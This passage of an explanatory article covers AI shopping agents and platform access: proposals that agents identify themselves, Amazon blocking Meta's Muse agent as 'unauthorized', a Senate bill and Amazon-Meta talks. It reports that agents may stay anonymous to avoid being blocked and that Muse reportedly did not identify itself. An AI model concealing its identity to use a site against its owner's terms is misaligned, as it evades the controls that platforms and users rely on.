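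Much of the disagreement comes from treating identification and permission as one decision. Amazon's rule against "ChatGPT-User" shows why an agent's maker might prefer to stay anonymous, since an agent that identifies itself is easy to block. A law could require agents to identify themselves and also forbid large platforms from rejecting them without a good reason, such as fraud or excessive traffic. Shops would then get the information they need for security without being able to block competitors at will. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* reports that Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill to create a federal framework for consumer agents. The bill's full title includes the words "Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer".

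Without such a law, the largest companies can bargain. Customers who sent Muse to Amazon in September saw a message that an "unauthorized AI agent" was violating the conditions they had accepted. Amazon evidently recognised Muse, although it says the agent did not identify itself. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

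By late November, however, Amazon and Meta were discussing how Muse might connect to the shop, according to the Fortune report that UA.News and Jolyen relay. The main issues were how Muse would show search results and advertising. Meta already has partnerships with Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy. Amazon and Meta have not reached an agreement, and any deal would probably need the approval of both chief executives. Meta can offer Amazon access to more than 10 million people who have set up Muse. A small company with a better shopping agent but few users would have much less to offer, so it would depend more on access to the ordinary website without asking Amazon first.
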